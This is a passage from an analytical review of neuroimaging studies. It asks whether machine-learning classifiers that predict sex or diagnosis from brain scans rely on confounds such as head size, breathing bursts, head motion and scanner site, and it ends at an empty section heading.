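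Children's scans also predict sex. Metoki and colleagues (2025), in *Brain functional connectivity, but not neuroanatomy, captures the interrelationship*, studied 3,129 children aged 9 to 11 and grouped them by whether their gender, as the study measured it, was aligned with their sex. More than a third counted as unaligned, so the category is much broader than transgender identity. A support vector machine trained on some of the aligned children predicted sex with 85% accuracy in other aligned children and 78% accuracy in the unaligned ones.

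The seven-point gap could mean that gender as well as sex affects connectivity. But the evidence is indirect, because neither connectivity nor brain anatomy could predict whether a child was aligned. The model had also trained only on aligned children, so any variable that differs between the two groups, such as how much they fidget, could make it less accurate on the other group. Metoki and colleagues checked two such variables and found that the children the model misclassified did not differ significantly from the rest in stage of puberty or family income.

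The comparison with anatomy may be more informative about confounding. Classifiers trained on cortical thickness and cortical volume were only 76% and 70% accurate for aligned children. If connectivity predicted sex only because it reflected head size, the classifier trained on volume should have been at least as accurate as the one trained on connectivity. The result therefore suggests that connectivity carries information about sex beyond head size, unless the volumes had already been adjusted for head size. That information could still come from breathing or movement.

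### The Stanford network

Srikanth Ryali, Vinod Menon and colleagues at Stanford University published the best-known study of this kind in February 2024. In the abstract, which Deric Bownds' MindBlog (2024) reprints in *Deep learning models reveal sex differences in human functional brain organization*, they reported a cross-validated accuracy above 90%, results that held across three independent cohorts totalling about 1,500 adults aged 20 to 35, and sex differences with effect sizes above 1.5. They concluded that their findings challenge "the notion of a continuum in male-female brain organization". Zeldovich (2024) reports in *AI Targets Location Where Female and Male Brains Differ* that the sample was 775 women and 733 men.

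Their model is a spatiotemporal deep neural network that takes the time series of the brain regions as input, rather than a matrix of correlations. Networks of this type typically slide small filters along the time series, each tuned to a short pattern of activity across regions, and combine the results into a score. The time series preserves information that correlations discard, such as the order and rhythm of events, but it could also preserve more information about confounds. In the Human Connectome Project's scans, a four-second breath spans five or six images, so the network could have learned from the rhythm of breathing unless earlier processing had removed it.

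Ryali and colleagues trained the network on data from the Human Connectome Project. *AI uncovers significant differences between male and female brains, study reveals* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) reports accuracies of 90.21% to 91.17% on that data, whereas Sapuan and colleagues list a peak of 94.72%. The results were similar across repeated scans of the same people. This shows that the network's output is stable, but it doesn't rule out confounds, because head size doesn't change between sessions and breathing habits may not either.

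In the more important test, the researchers applied the network to other cohorts without further training (GEN, *AI finds women and men differ with respect to brain organization*). According to Stanford Medicine (2024), these scans came from several sites in the United States and Europe, and the model "could almost always tell" a woman's scan from a man's. Neither the abstract nor the press release gives the accuracy for each outside cohort. The study's critics put the error rate at 18%, the only overall figure in the published debate.

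The press release *Breakthrough AI model distinguishes male and female brains with over 90% accuracy* (Dolan, 2024) lists three checks for confounds. Ryali and colleagues repeated the analysis with other ways of dividing the brain into regions and with other methods of reducing artefacts, and they evaluated head movement. The list does not include brain size. The press release also argues that success in several datasets "controls for many confounds". Such success is evidence against quirks of a particular scanner or recruitment drive, but it does not rule out head size, which differs between men and women in every cohort.

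To find out which regions mattered, the researchers used integrated gradients. This technique gradually changes a neutral reference input into a person's scan and adds up how much each part of the input moves the model's score along the way. The contributions sum to the difference between the scores for the scan and the reference input. The regions with the largest and most consistent sex differences were in the default mode network, which is most active when people think about themselves or let their minds wander; the striatum, which is involved in habits and rewards; and the limbic network, which is involved in emotion. For the default mode network, Beautiful Minds' *Researchers are able to classify male and female brains with >90% accuracy* reports effect sizes above 2.0.

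These effect sizes describe contributions to the network's score, not connectivity or any other direct measurement of the brain. For a single feature of the brain, an effect size of 2.0 would be enormous, and by the single-feature formula it would allow 84% accuracy on its own. But the contributions add up to the score, and the network was trained to give men and women different scores, so some contributions have to differ between the sexes if the training succeeded. Large values therefore show which regions the network used, but not how much men and women differ in those regions. Menon similarly told Zeldovich that the study set out to find where the differences were, not what they were.

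Ryali and colleagues also built one model that predicted men's performance on cognitive tests from the features and another that predicted women's, and each failed for the other sex. Stanford presents this as evidence that the brain differences matter for behaviour. If the finding holds up, it would be harder to attribute to a scanner artefact than the sex classification alone. But a model can reach significance in one group and miss it in the other even when the underlying relationship is similar in both, so Stanford's interpretation depends on whether the two relationships differ significantly from each other. The abstract and press release don't give enough detail to tell.

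In an earlier study by much of the same team, *Deep learning identifies robust gender differences in functional brain organization*, Supekar, de los Angeles and colleagues (2022) trained a network to distinguish autistic men and boys from autistic women and girls. It was 83.4% accurate on an independent autistic cohort and 66.7% accurate on people without autism. The researchers were looking for differences specific to autism, and the lower accuracy in people without autism is consistent with such differences. However, they put the prevalence of autism at 1 in 42 males and 1 in 189 females. In a cohort with that ratio, labelling everyone male would be 82% accurate. Without the cohort's sex ratio or a balanced accuracy, readers can't tell whether the network did much better than that or barely better.

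### The argument over the Stanford study

In their 2025 letter, Lockhart and colleagues raise several objections to Ryali and colleagues' paper. Most are about how much men and women overlap, and only one is directly about confounding.

The first objection is that the high accuracy "did not generalize out-of-sample", since the network misclassified 18% of people in new data. That equals the average error in the studies of the previous 12 years, so the letter describes the finding as neither new nor evidence of a discontinuity between the sexes. The objection is fair against the claim of 90% accuracy and Stanford's "almost always", because the network misclassified nearly one person in five. But it goes too far if it implies that the network learned nothing general. An accuracy of 82% on people from other studies is far above chance and much better than the 65.7% that Weis and colleagues reached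 in 1000BRAINS, although their outside sample differed more in age.

A second objection concerns a plot in which men and women form two separate clouds. Ryali and colleagues drew it with t-SNE, which places people with similar measurements close together. According to the letter, they plotted only the measures with the largest sex differences within the sample. The measures came from the network, which had already learned to separate the sexes. A plot made this way would show two clouds whether or not the scans of new people fall into two groups. The network misclassified about 9% of people in cross-validation and 18% elsewhere, so the separation can't be as clean as it looks.

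Leonard Sax, a family doctor, wrote about the study for the Institute for Family Studies in *New Brain Research Confirms That Gender Differences Are Hardwired*. He told readers that the plot showed "no overlap" between women's and men's brain activity, and quoted Ryali and colleagues describing their results as "refuting this continuum hypothesis". The classification results support neither statement, because a classifier can be accurate even if brain activity varies along a continuum.

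Lockhart and colleagues also object to Ryali and colleagues' use of the word "fingerprint" for each person's pattern of contributions, because these patterns measure how closely someone resembles one of two categories rather than identifying an individual. They think this approach is more likely to hinder personalised medicine than to advance it. They add that the regions the network relied on take part in so many mental functions that neuroscientists learn little from naming them. Both objections concern interpretation and would apply even if every confound had been removed.

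On confounding, the letter objects that Ryali and colleagues mention total brain volume in their introduction but never analyse it. It argues that volume affects the ratio of white to grey matter, the folding of the cortex, and the balance of connections within and between the hemispheres, and that brain size drives the accuracy of sex classifiers, even those that use functional data.

For the functional data, the letter cites a 2018 study of the Human Connectome Project by Zhang, Dougherty and colleagues. Weis and colleagues cite what appears to be the same study for nearly the opposite conclusion. The study found that connectivity could predict both sex and brain volume, but that the connections most useful for predicting each overlapped by less than 20%. Zhang, Dougherty and colleagues concluded that volume does not dominate sex prediction. The low overlap is weak evidence for this, because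 equally accurate models can rely on different connections. The ability to predict volume from connectivity is also weak evidence for the letter's claim, because it shows only that a sex classifier could use brain size.

The disagreement about accuracy turns out to matter for confounding as well. Guessing from head size alone gave the right answer for 83% of the young adults in Joel and colleagues' sample. If the Stanford network's true accuracy is 82%, head size could in principle account for all of it. If it is 90%, head size can't be the only source. Under the formula for independent, normally distributed features, 83% accuracy corresponds to a difference of 1.91 standard deviations and 90% to 2.56. What remains for everything else is

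√(2.56² − 1.91²) ≈ 1.71

which would be enough to classify sex with 80% accuracy on its own. This is a minimum, because it assumes that the network can recover head size perfectly from the time series. So the result within the Human Connectome Project is decent evidence that the network used something other than head size, provided that there was no leakage. That something could be brain function, but breathing is another candidate, and so is any other bodily difference that affects the signal.

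*Trust the AI Scientist*, a Fairer Disputations essay responding to Sax, discusses breathing and head motion, which the letter does not. It describes movement in the scanner and fluctuations elsewhere in the body as well-known sources of noise that might let a network identify sex from irrelevant information. Ryali and colleagues' check on head movement addresses part of this concern, but the published summaries mention no check on breathing.

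Sax and the critics also disagree about the origin of the differences. Sax calls them hardwired. Gina Rippon, a co-author of the letter, points out that every participant had lived for at least 20 years as a man or a woman in a Western society. Stanford Medicine notes that the study doesn't address whether the differences arise early in life or come from hormones or social circumstances. This question is separate from confounding, because a classifier that detected a real difference in brain function would not be using a shortcut, even if the difference came entirely from upbringing.

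### Differences that recur across datasets

Some better evidence for functional sex differences comes from studies that compare group averages instead of training a classifier to maximize its score. These studies can show the direction of a difference and whether that direction is the same in another dataset.

*Generalizable sex differences in functional brain organization follow the cortical hierarchy* (Luo, Hettwer and colleagues, 2026) compared connectivity in four datasets totaling 3,355 people aged 5 to 23. In all four, males had stronger connectivity between functional networks, and females had stronger connectivity within them, especially within the default mode network. Weis and colleagues cite earlier studies of adults that also found stronger connectivity within the default mode network in women. A confound that raised every correlation in one sex would not produce this pattern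 by itself, since each sex has higher values for some connections, but a confound that affects some connections more than others could.

*Reproducible sex differences in personalised functional network topography in youth* examines where each child's networks lie on the surface of the brain. An earlier study of 693 young people had found sex differences in this layout, mostly in networks involved in complex thought rather than basic sensation and movement. The new study found them again in 6,437 children, with effects that were similar in size or larger. The two samples differed in age range, scanners, sites and family background, so the result is unlikely to come from the way one team recruited or scanned its participants. The large sample also makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the result could still come from a bodily difference between boys and girls that affects scans on every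 scanner.

Scans of people performing tasks give more direct evidence on whether brain size explains the sex differences. Liu, Mahony and colleagues (2026), in *Robust but independent sex differences in human brain function, structure, and behavior*, analysed more than 700 hours of fMRI from 978 people doing seven tasks. They found reproducible sex differences in activation across 85% of the cortex. These differences were small to moderate and mostly specific to one task, and they did not match the regional differences in brain volume. If volume caused them, we would expect the two patterns to match at least roughly and the same regions to differ in every task. This makes it more plausible that resting-state scans also contain real functional differences, though much smaller ones than an effect size of 1.5 suggests.

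Armin Raznahan, a co-author of the study, was not involved in developing the Stanford network. In 2024, he had told Zeldovich that the work "convincingly shows" that a powerful computer can guess a person's sex from patterns of brain activity at rest. The network's accuracy is evidence for little more than that.

### A review of 35 studies

Sapuan and colleagues tried to establish how far confounds explain results across the field. They searched three databases for studies that used machine learning to classify the sex of healthy people from scans taken at 3 tesla, a common magnet strength in research. They found 112 records and included 35 studies, which had more than 110,000 participants in total.

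Accuracy ranged from 67.5% to 94.7% for resting-state scans, from 56.0% to 98.06% for ordinary structural scans, and from 55.0% to 93.3% for diffusion scans, which trace the movement of water along nerve fibres. Seventeen of the studies examined young adults, mainly from the Human Connectome Project, so many of the high scores come from overlapping groups of people and are not fully independent of one another.

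According to the review, "only a minority" of the high-accuracy studies corrected for total intracranial volume or tested their models on data from another scanner, but it gives no count of the studies that did either. It judges the overall risk of bias to be moderate to high and concludes that many models may be identifying physical size, which is a reasonable warning. It also reports that studies without a correction for head size had consistently higher accuracies. However, these studies differ in their models, samples and types of scan too, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the correction. Comparing the same model on the same people with and without the correction would be more convincing. The review cites one structural study that did this and found much smaller sex differences after the correction.

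A scanner's signature can't help a model tell men from women if the same machine scanned everyone. The review overlooks this when it warns that a model trained on data from a single site may reach high accuracy by learning the scanner's signature. A model trained on one scanner may well fail on another, because it has learned what sex differences look like on the first. That would make its accuracy less general, but not inflated.

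The review also contains reporting errors. The abstract says the search ran through January 2024, but the methods section dates it to 19 January 2026. Neither date fits the list of studies well. The list includes Ryali and colleagues' paper, published on 20 February 2024, but nothing dated later than 2024, which would be odd for a search made in 2026. The abstract also gives 96.0% as the top accuracy for diffusion scans, but that study reached 96.0% by combining diffusion with two kinds of structural scan, and only 83.0% with diffusion alone. The abstract also claims that deep learning "consistently outperformed" traditional methods, although the review describes a study in which logistic regression, a simple linear method, beat a neural network by 95.8% to 91.4%.

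Sapuan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not register their protocol in advance, which makes it harder to check whether they changed their criteria along the way. They also assessed study quality in a narrative, with criteria adapted from two existing tools, instead of publishing a score for each study. The review is therefore useful as a catalogue of reported accuracies, but it can't show how much of that accuracy comes from head size. Sapuan and colleagues also warn that accuracy might "drop to chance levels" on another dataset. They support this by citing a language-task study with 75.9% accuracy, although one of the 35 papers in their review, by Weis and colleagues, describes a whole-brain classifier that did drop to chance on another dataset.

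## Measurements of motion, breathing and head size in the scanner

Researchers have measured how much breathing, head size and head movement differ between men and women and how each affects the fMRI signal, often in the same Human Connectome Project volunteers whose scans trained the classifiers. The size of each difference limits how much of a classifier's accuracy that factor could explain, and this limit is much higher for head size than for breathing or head movement.

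### From a breath to a correlation

When people breathe deeply or quickly, they exhale more carbon dioxide, so its level in the blood falls. Blood flow to the brain then decreases, and so does the fMRI signal. Shallow breathing or a pause in breathing has the opposite effect.

Because these changes reach the whole brain, they also raise the correlations between regions. If the same fluctuation accounts for 20% of the variance in each of two otherwise unrelated signals, the signals will correlate at 0.20. A 20% share is realistic. In an average over 1,500 scans, Bayrak, Hansen and colleagues (2025, *DeepPhysioRecon*) found that slow changes in breathing and heart rate together explained between 6.5% and 33% of the signal's variance, depending on the brain region.

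Lynch and colleagues looked for the effects of breathing in 1,760 scans, four from each of 440 young adults. Every participant had worn an elastic belt around the abdomen that recorded their breathing. The researchers drew each scan as a greyscale picture, with a row for every voxel and time running from left to right, and placed the belt recording above it. A change that affects the whole brain appears as a vertical band.

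Two breathing patterns kept appearing alongside these bands. One was a single breath much deeper than those around it. The other, which the researchers called a burst, was a run of deep breaths that tapered into shallow ones. Bursts often lasted 30 to 50 seconds and often followed one another for several minutes.

Lynch and colleagues averaged the signal around 35 examples of each pattern. After a deep breath, the signal rose briefly, fell to its lowest point at about 15 seconds and recovered by about 30 seconds. After the start of a burst, it reached its lowest point after more than 20 seconds and recovered at around 40 seconds. Deep breaths also move the head, so they examined 35 head movements unrelated to breathing. These produced no brain-wide change, which makes movement an unlikely cause of the bands.

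Carbon dioxide may only partly explain brain-wide changes in the scan signal. In *Widespread Autonomic Physiological Coupling Across the Brain-Body Axis*, Bolt, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared scans of people breathing freely with scans in which the carbon dioxide in their exhaled breath was held steady. The main brain-wide pattern explained 28% of the signal's variance during free breathing and 25% when carbon dioxide was steady, and its layout across the brain was nearly identical in the two conditions (*r* = 0.95). They attribute much of this pattern to changes in arousal, which affect breathing, heart rate, blood vessels and neural activity at about the same time.

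The experiment examined ordinary fluctuations rather than bursts, so carbon dioxide could still be the main cause of the large swings that Lynch and colleagues saw. But if breathing and neural activity change together, subtracting everything that tracks breathing could also remove some of the brain activity that researchers want to study.

### How men and women breathe in the scanner

Lynch and colleagues picked three groups of 21 unrelated people using only the breathing records and the pictures of the signal. One group had mostly bursts, another had mostly deep breaths, and the third had neither. The researchers then compared the groups on hundreds of other recorded variables and found differences in dozens of measurements of brain structure. Sex explained nearly all of these differences. Fourteen of the 21 people in the burst group were men, compared with five in the deep-breath group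 and six in the third group.

Two of the researchers also rated scans one by one, practising on 41 people before independently judging the 1,596 scans of the other 399 without knowing anyone's sex. They agreed about bursts in 87% of scans and about deep breaths in 89%. They identified bursts in 45% of men's scans and 35% of women's, and deep breaths in 54% of men's and 52% of women's. Both raters found significantly more bursts among men in the first 100 people and again in the next 299, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

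Lynch and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the reflex that controls breathing. The reflex drives breathing when carbon dioxide is high and stops driving it when the level falls below a threshold. If someone breathes hard enough to push carbon dioxide below the threshold, their breathing fades until carbon dioxide builds up again, which can set off another round of deep breaths. Women's thresholds are further below their resting level than men's, so starting the cycle in women takes a larger disturbance.

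Some evidence from outside the scanner supports this. Giving women testosterone narrows the gap between the resting level and the threshold. In a study on Mount Everest, women had far less of this waxing and waning breathing than men. The researchers also considered snoring and blocked airways as causes. Both are more common in people with obesity, but bursts were unrelated to body mass index in either sex. If the reflex is the cause, men should have more bursts in other datasets too, so external validation would not expose a classifier that relied on bursts, just as it would not expose one that relied on head size.

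People with bursts in more of their scans also tended to have higher connectivity. Lynch and colleagues measured each person's global functional connectivity by taking the median correlation between all pairs of grey matter voxels in each scan and averaging it over the four scans. This measure correlated at 0.53 with the number of scans that contained bursts, which statistically accounted for about 28% of the variation between people. Its correlation with deep breaths was only 0.18.

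The 0.53 figure may be somewhat inflated because the raters could see the fMRI signal next to the breathing record, and a burst is easier to spot when it coincides with strong bands. But when the researchers compared scans of the same person, correlations across most of the brain were higher in the scans with bursts than in those without, especially among regions involved in vision, hearing, touch and movement. Head size and anything else that stays constant from scan to scan can't explain this difference.

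Standard cleaning did not remove the effect of bursts. It remained after FIX, a program that splits a scan into components and removes those that look like artefacts. The Human Connectome Project distributes data cleaned with FIX, and More and colleagues used this version for their sex classifier. The effect also remained when Lynch and colleagues subtracted estimates of head movement and discarded unstable images. Subtracting the average signal of the grey matter removed most of the effect of deep breaths, but bursts still left a pattern in the correlations. The effect of a burst reaches different parts of the brain several seconds apart, so a single average can't capture it.

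Men had higher global connectivity than women. This difference remained when the researchers adjusted for head size alone and when they added measures of head movement. It stopped being significant only when they modelled head size and breathing together. They caution that a third variable related to both could be responsible, and they claim only that breathing can produce sex differences in connectivity, not that it explains all of them. Global connectivity is a single average, so men and women could have the same average and still differ in which connections are strong.

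Bursts are a poor guide to a person's sex. Suppose half the scans in a dataset come from men, and someone guesses "male" whenever a scan contains bursts and "female" otherwise. The guess will be right for 45% of the men's scans and 65% of the women's, for an accuracy of

0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.55

Using four scans per person would raise the 55% accuracy to about 59% if the scans were independent, and to less in practice because people tend to breathe similarly from scan to scan. The presence of bursts therefore can't explain an accuracy of 90%, or even 70%. But the 55% limit applies only to whether bursts are present. A network that works on the full time series might classify people more accurately from their breathing, since it could also use the strength of the bursts or the breathing rate.

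### Head size and the receiving coils

A scanner detects the signal with coils arranged around the head. Lynch and colleagues point out that a larger head brings the brain closer to these coils, which can change the signal-to-noise ratio. According to *The confound of head position in within-session connectome fingerprinting in infants*, shifting a baby's head by 20 mm in a coil designed for newborns could roughly halve this ratio. The effect may differ in adult coils.

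Independent noise in the signals from two brain regions weakens the measured correlation between them. If the true signals correlate at 0.5 and noise makes up 20% of the variance in each measured signal, the measured correlation will be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If noise makes up 30%, it will be 0.35. A group with noisier scans will therefore seem to have weaker connectivity even if the true correlations are just as strong.

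*Autistic vs. Control Differences in MRI Scan Quality Across ABIDE-II Sites* (Pinheiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) found a lower signal-to-noise ratio in males than in females after adjusting for site, age, diagnosis and IQ. The scans came from ABIDE-II, a collection that pools data on autistic people and controls from many research centres. The gap was 0.795 units, and the standard deviation remaining after adjustment was about 1.19. This gives a Cohen's *d* of roughly 0.67, enough to classify sex with about 63% accuracy if the values are normally distributed. From the distance to the coils alone, we might expect men to have the clearer signal instead, which would fit their higher global connectivity in Lynch and colleagues' data.

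So the signal-to-noise ratio could be a more useful clue to sex than bursts are, but distance from the coils can't be the only reason it differs between the sexes. Pinheiro and colleagues suggest that the difference might come from anatomy or from how males and females were spread across sites. Adjusting for site makes the second explanation less likely.

Brain size is a far better predictor of sex, and the 83% accuracy in Joel and colleagues' sample is typical. *Classifying sex with volume-matched brain MRI* (Ebel, Domin and colleagues, 2023) studied 3,298 adults from north-eastern Germany. Men's intracranial volume averaged 1,609 ml and women's 1,406 ml. Classifying everyone below 1,530 ml as female and everyone else as male was correct for 82.2% of them.

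The sex difference in intracranial volume is about as large in the Human Connectome Project. Sanchis-Segura, Ibañez-Gual and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of different intracranial volume correction methods on univariate sex differences*, compared 444 men and 444 women from the project and found a difference of 213 ml, or *d* = 1.86. The formula Φ(*d*/2) converts this *d* to an accuracy of 82%. The researchers also trained 12 types of classifier on intracranial volume alone. Their average accuracy was about 84% on the people used for training, about 83% on others from the same project, and 78% in a separate Spanish sample of 342 young adults.

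Adding bursts to brain size as an independent feature would raise accuracy only from 82% to about 83%, even with the optimistic 59% accuracy from bursts across four scans.

These figures come from structural scans, which measure volume directly. A resting-state classifier can detect head size only through its effects on connectivity, so head size may contribute much less to its accuracy than the 82% figure suggests.

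### How head movement changes correlations

The usual measure of head movement is framewise displacement. Software estimates the head's position in each image as three numbers for location and three for rotation, then adds up the absolute changes in all six since the previous image. It converts each rotation to millimetres by calculating how far the rotation would move a point 50 mm from the centre of the head. For example, if the head shifts by 0.05 mm and rotates by 0.1°, the framewise displacement is 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.14 mm.

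Studies take images at different intervals, and some filter out the apparent movement caused by breathing, so their motion figures aren't directly comparable. A head that drifts steadily moves farther between images taken 2 seconds apart than between images taken 0.72 seconds apart.

Even small movements affect the signal. Voxels stay fixed relative to the scanner, so when the head moves, each voxel covers slightly different tissue. According to *Considerations for MRI study design and implementation in pediatric and clinical populations*, a shift of half a voxel's width is enough to mix the signals of two parts of the brain. Software can realign the images afterwards, but it doesn't undo the changes that movement causes in the magnetic field and the magnetisation of the tissue.

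Movement distorts the correlations between brain regions in a way that depends on how far apart the regions are. It tends to disturb neighbouring regions similarly, which makes their signals more alike, but can disturb distant regions differently. A person who moves more will therefore seem to have stronger short-range and weaker long-range connections.

Researchers recognised the seriousness of this problem in 2012, when Jonathan Power and colleagues showed that movements of less than a millimetre cause systematic false correlations, even after standard corrections. *Removing motion and physiological artifacts from intrinsic BOLD fluctuations* also describes a study of 1,000 people by Van Dijk and colleagues. They found that movement weakened long-distance correlations and strengthened local ones, although it did not cause most of the correlations in resting-state data. Groups that moved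 by different amounts therefore appeared to differ in connectivity. The finding undermined an earlier claim about how connectivity develops with age, because younger children move more, and their long-range connections would look weaker even if their brains were organised like those of older children.

Researchers now routinely check for motion artifacts by correlating the strength of each connection between brain regions with how much each person moved. *Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates* describes a version of this check that adjusts for age and sex. If many connections still correlate with movement after the data are cleaned, the cleaning has not worked well enough.

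Xifra-Porxas, Kassinopoulos and Mitsis (2021) created artificial data from 1,568 Human Connectome Project scans to study each bodily influence separately (*Physiological and motion signatures in static and time-varying functional connectivity*). They estimated how much of the signal came from one influence, such as head movement, and replaced the rest with random signals. Any consistent pattern in the resulting connectivity matrix had to come from that influence.

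Slow changes in breathing and heart rate raised correlations everywhere, most of all in the visual network. Chest movement during breathing, which disturbs the magnetic field, raised correlations within each half of the brain. Head movement mainly affected connections within the visual network, within the networks for touch and movement, and within the default mode network. The Stanford model for classifying sex relied heavily on the default mode network. Because head movement affects connections there, a classifier's reliance on that network is not evidence that it detected neural activity.

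Xifra-Porxas and colleagues tested several ways of cleaning the data, and none completely removed the pattern caused by head movement. FIX almost eliminated the effect of chest movement but left most of the effect of slow changes in breathing and heart rate. Subtracting the brain's average signal removed the effect of these slow changes well, but seemed to overcorrect and reverse it in some scans.

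### Which groups move more

Whether males move more than females depends on the sample. More and colleagues found no difference in average framewise displacement in either of their two groups from the Human Connectome Project. Pinheiro and colleagues also found that sex did not significantly predict movement in ABIDE-II after they adjusted for age, diagnosis, IQ and site.

But Metoki and colleagues found a difference among their 3,129 preadolescents, with boys averaging 0.13 mm of movement and girls 0.12 mm. With so many children, the difference was highly significant (*p* < 0.001), but *d* was only about 0.13, so a guess based on movement alone would be right about 53% of the time. The gap may be larger among children in general, because the researchers kept only those with at least eight minutes of nearly motionless data. They subtracted the linear effects of movement and stage of puberty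 from the features before classifying sex, so the difference in average movement is unlikely to explain much of their 85% accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues' adjustment for movement, signal quality and brain size also suggests that movement plays a small part in adults. The sex differences in individual connections before the adjustment correlated with those after it at 0.89 in the Human Connectome Project and 0.67 in the UK Biobank. The differences may still have shrunk, because halving every one of them would leave a perfect correlation.

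Movement is more of a problem for studies of diagnosis. Pinheiro and colleagues compared 579 autistic people with 698 controls. The median framewise displacement was 0.101 mm in the autistic group and 0.081 mm among controls, and autistic people moved more at 12 of the 14 sites that scanned both groups. In a model that adjusted for age, sex, IQ and site, the average difference was 0.063 mm. This is about three times the gap between the medians, probably because a minority of autistic participants moved a great deal.

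Bryant, Aquino and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting interpretable signatures of whole-brain dynamics through systematic comparison*, found that people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or autism moved more than controls. They found no such difference for people with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but with only about 40 in that group, they could easily have missed a modest one.

The simplest remedy is to exclude people who moved too much, but this removes more patients than controls. Pinheiro and colleagues applied two common thresholds, excluding anyone whose average displacement exceeded 0.2 mm or who moved more than 0.2 mm in over a fifth of their images.

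| Reason for exclusion | Autistic people | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Average displacement above 0.2 mm | 21.4% | 11.9% |
| More than 20% of images above 0.2 mm | 29.9% | 18.2% |
| Either | 30.9% | 18.5% |

Excluding people who fail the thresholds could leave a sample that no longer represents autistic people in general. Pinheiro and colleagues warn that it may favour participants who tolerate scanning well or need less support. Their own data give little sign that it favours people with higher IQs, since the autistic people who failed the thresholds had a slightly higher average IQ (107.6) than those who passed (104.2). The two groups could still differ in other ways, such as anxiety or sensitivity to noise.

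The exclusion rates also show that movement is a weak diagnostic test. If we classified everyone who failed either threshold as autistic and everyone else as a control, we would correctly classify 30.9% of the autistic people and 81.5% of the controls, for a balanced accuracy of 56%. Detailed movement records might do better, but two groups can overlap heavily in how much they move even when their exclusion rates differ greatly.

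Despite the extra movement, the average correlation across the brain did not differ significantly between autistic people and controls, and neither did the amount by which the signal changed from one image to the next. Movement could still be a confound, because if short-range correlations rise and long-range correlations fall, the average can stay the same while the pattern that a classifier uses changes.

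### From a group difference to a classifier's decision

A neural network can extract information about the body from fMRI data. Bayrak and colleagues trained one on scans of 375 Human Connectome Project volunteers to reconstruct changes in breathing and heart rate from the average signals of 497 brain regions. For people it had not trained on, its estimate of breathing correlated with the recording from a breathing belt at a median of 0.68, and its estimate of heart rate correlated with the recorded rate at 0.63. When the researchers compared each estimate with another person's recording, the average correlation was close to zero.

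Without further training, the network also reconstructed breathing from 23 scans made on a different scanner, with a median correlation above 0.6. Data from the best single brain region were enough for a correlation of about 0.5. The researchers had deliberately left the effects of head movement in the data because these help to reconstruct breathing, so a network might recover less from more heavily cleaned scans.

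A sex classifier could therefore learn to use breathing. But even when a confound differs between men and women and alters connectivity, a particular classifier may rely on something else. For example, if bursts raised two correlations by the same amount, a classifier that used only the difference between them would be unaffected.

A more direct check may be possible with Lynch and colleagues' data, because many volunteers had bursts in some scans but not in others. If a classifier relied on bursts, it should score a man's scans as more male when they contain bursts than when they don't. Measuring how often men and women have bursts can't show whether the classifier relies on them, because it doesn't test the classifier.

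Xifra-Porxas and colleagues ran a related test on recognising individuals by their connectivity. Matrices that contained only the effects of bodily processes and movement were enough to match two scans of the same person up to 40% of the time, well above chance. Removing these effects from the data improved recognition, when it should have made it worse if recognition depended mainly on them. This suggests that connectivity also carries stable information about individuals that comes from neural activity.

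## Experiments on site, scanner and recruitment

Datasets pooled from many centres often have the kind of imbalance described earlier, with more patients or more men at some sites than at others, because each centre recruits differently.

Researchers have tested how easily a network can recognise where a scan was made and, less often, how much a disease classifier relies on that information. Most of these experiments used structural scans, which show the brain's anatomy. There is less evidence on how strongly site affects functional connectivity.

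### How a site leaves its mark

Scanners differ in the strength of their main magnet and in the coils that pick up the signal. Centres also choose their own sequence, the timed series of radio pulses and magnetic field changes that produces an image. These choices affect how bright each tissue looks and how noisy the image is. Manufacturers use their own software to reconstruct the image from the raw signal. In fMRI, the interval between images and the length of the scan also vary.

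In *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, Souza, Winder and colleagues (2024) at the University of Calgary studied such differences in a database of 1,880 structural scans from 41 centres. The centres used 19 scanner models from three manufacturers, with magnets of 1.5 or 3 tesla. The researchers found ring-shaped artefacts in the scans from one contributing study, BioCog. When they plotted the features that a trained network had extracted, a small group of scans sat apart from the rest, and they suggest that these artefacts were the reason.

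The database is close to balanced overall, with Parkinson's disease in 46% of people, but OASIS, one of the contributing studies, supplied only healthy people. A model that recognises an OASIS scan can therefore label it "healthy" without detecting anything about the disease. The centres also recruited different kinds of patient. The Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative mainly sought newly diagnosed people, while BioCog took patients at every stage who were without dementia when they joined.

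A site label therefore stands for both a scanner and a group of people. The best way to separate the two is to scan the same people at several sites, because recruitment can't explain a difference between two scans of one person. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) describes a study by Yamashita and colleagues that did this. Equipment differences and recruitment differences were each about as large as the effects of the psychiatric disorders under study.

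### Asking a network for the site

Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, trained a network to identify which of 41 centres had taken a T1-weighted scan, the most common type of structural scan, in which white matter looks brighter than grey matter. The network was right 85% of the time. Guessing would be right 2.4% of the time if the centres had contributed equal numbers of scans, but the real baseline is higher because some contributed more than others.

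The researchers then harmonised the intensities, which makes brightness more comparable between scans. Accuracy stayed at 85%, so the network could reach that accuracy without the brightness differences that this step removes. It could still have used noise, sharpness or the shape of the brain.

To test shape alone, they trained another network on deformation maps, which record how much each point of a brain had to expand or shrink to fit the template. These maps contain no brightness values, yet the network still identified the centre 54% of the time. Part of this accuracy could come from differences between the volunteers, since a centre that recruits older people will scan more shrunken brains. Scanners can also change how anatomy appears, because software locates the edge of the cortex from a change in brightness. Both disease status and scanner type were significantly related to the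 networks' decisions.

Rahbar showed that a classifier can identify the scanning site even from a very coarse image. He took structural scans of 331 people from six centres in the ABIDE-I autism collection and shrank each one to a grid of 12 × 12 × 12 values, with each cell covering about 14 mm of the head in each direction. A linear classifier trained on these 1,728 values scored 0.95 for site, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 96%. With the same grids, the score for sex was only 0.33, or a balanced accuracy of about 67%.

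Rahbar deliberately did very little processing. He didn't remove the skull or align the heads to a template, so the classifier may have recognised a centre from how the head sat in the frame. Head position can't fully explain site signatures in general, because the Calgary group removed the skull and aligned the heads in the scans that gave 85%.

He also checked whether differences between the people at each centre could explain the result. After he subtracted the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the features of three neural networks, the features kept at least 95% of their original scores for predicting site. Unrecorded characteristics and head movement could still contribute.

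### What a probe can and can't show

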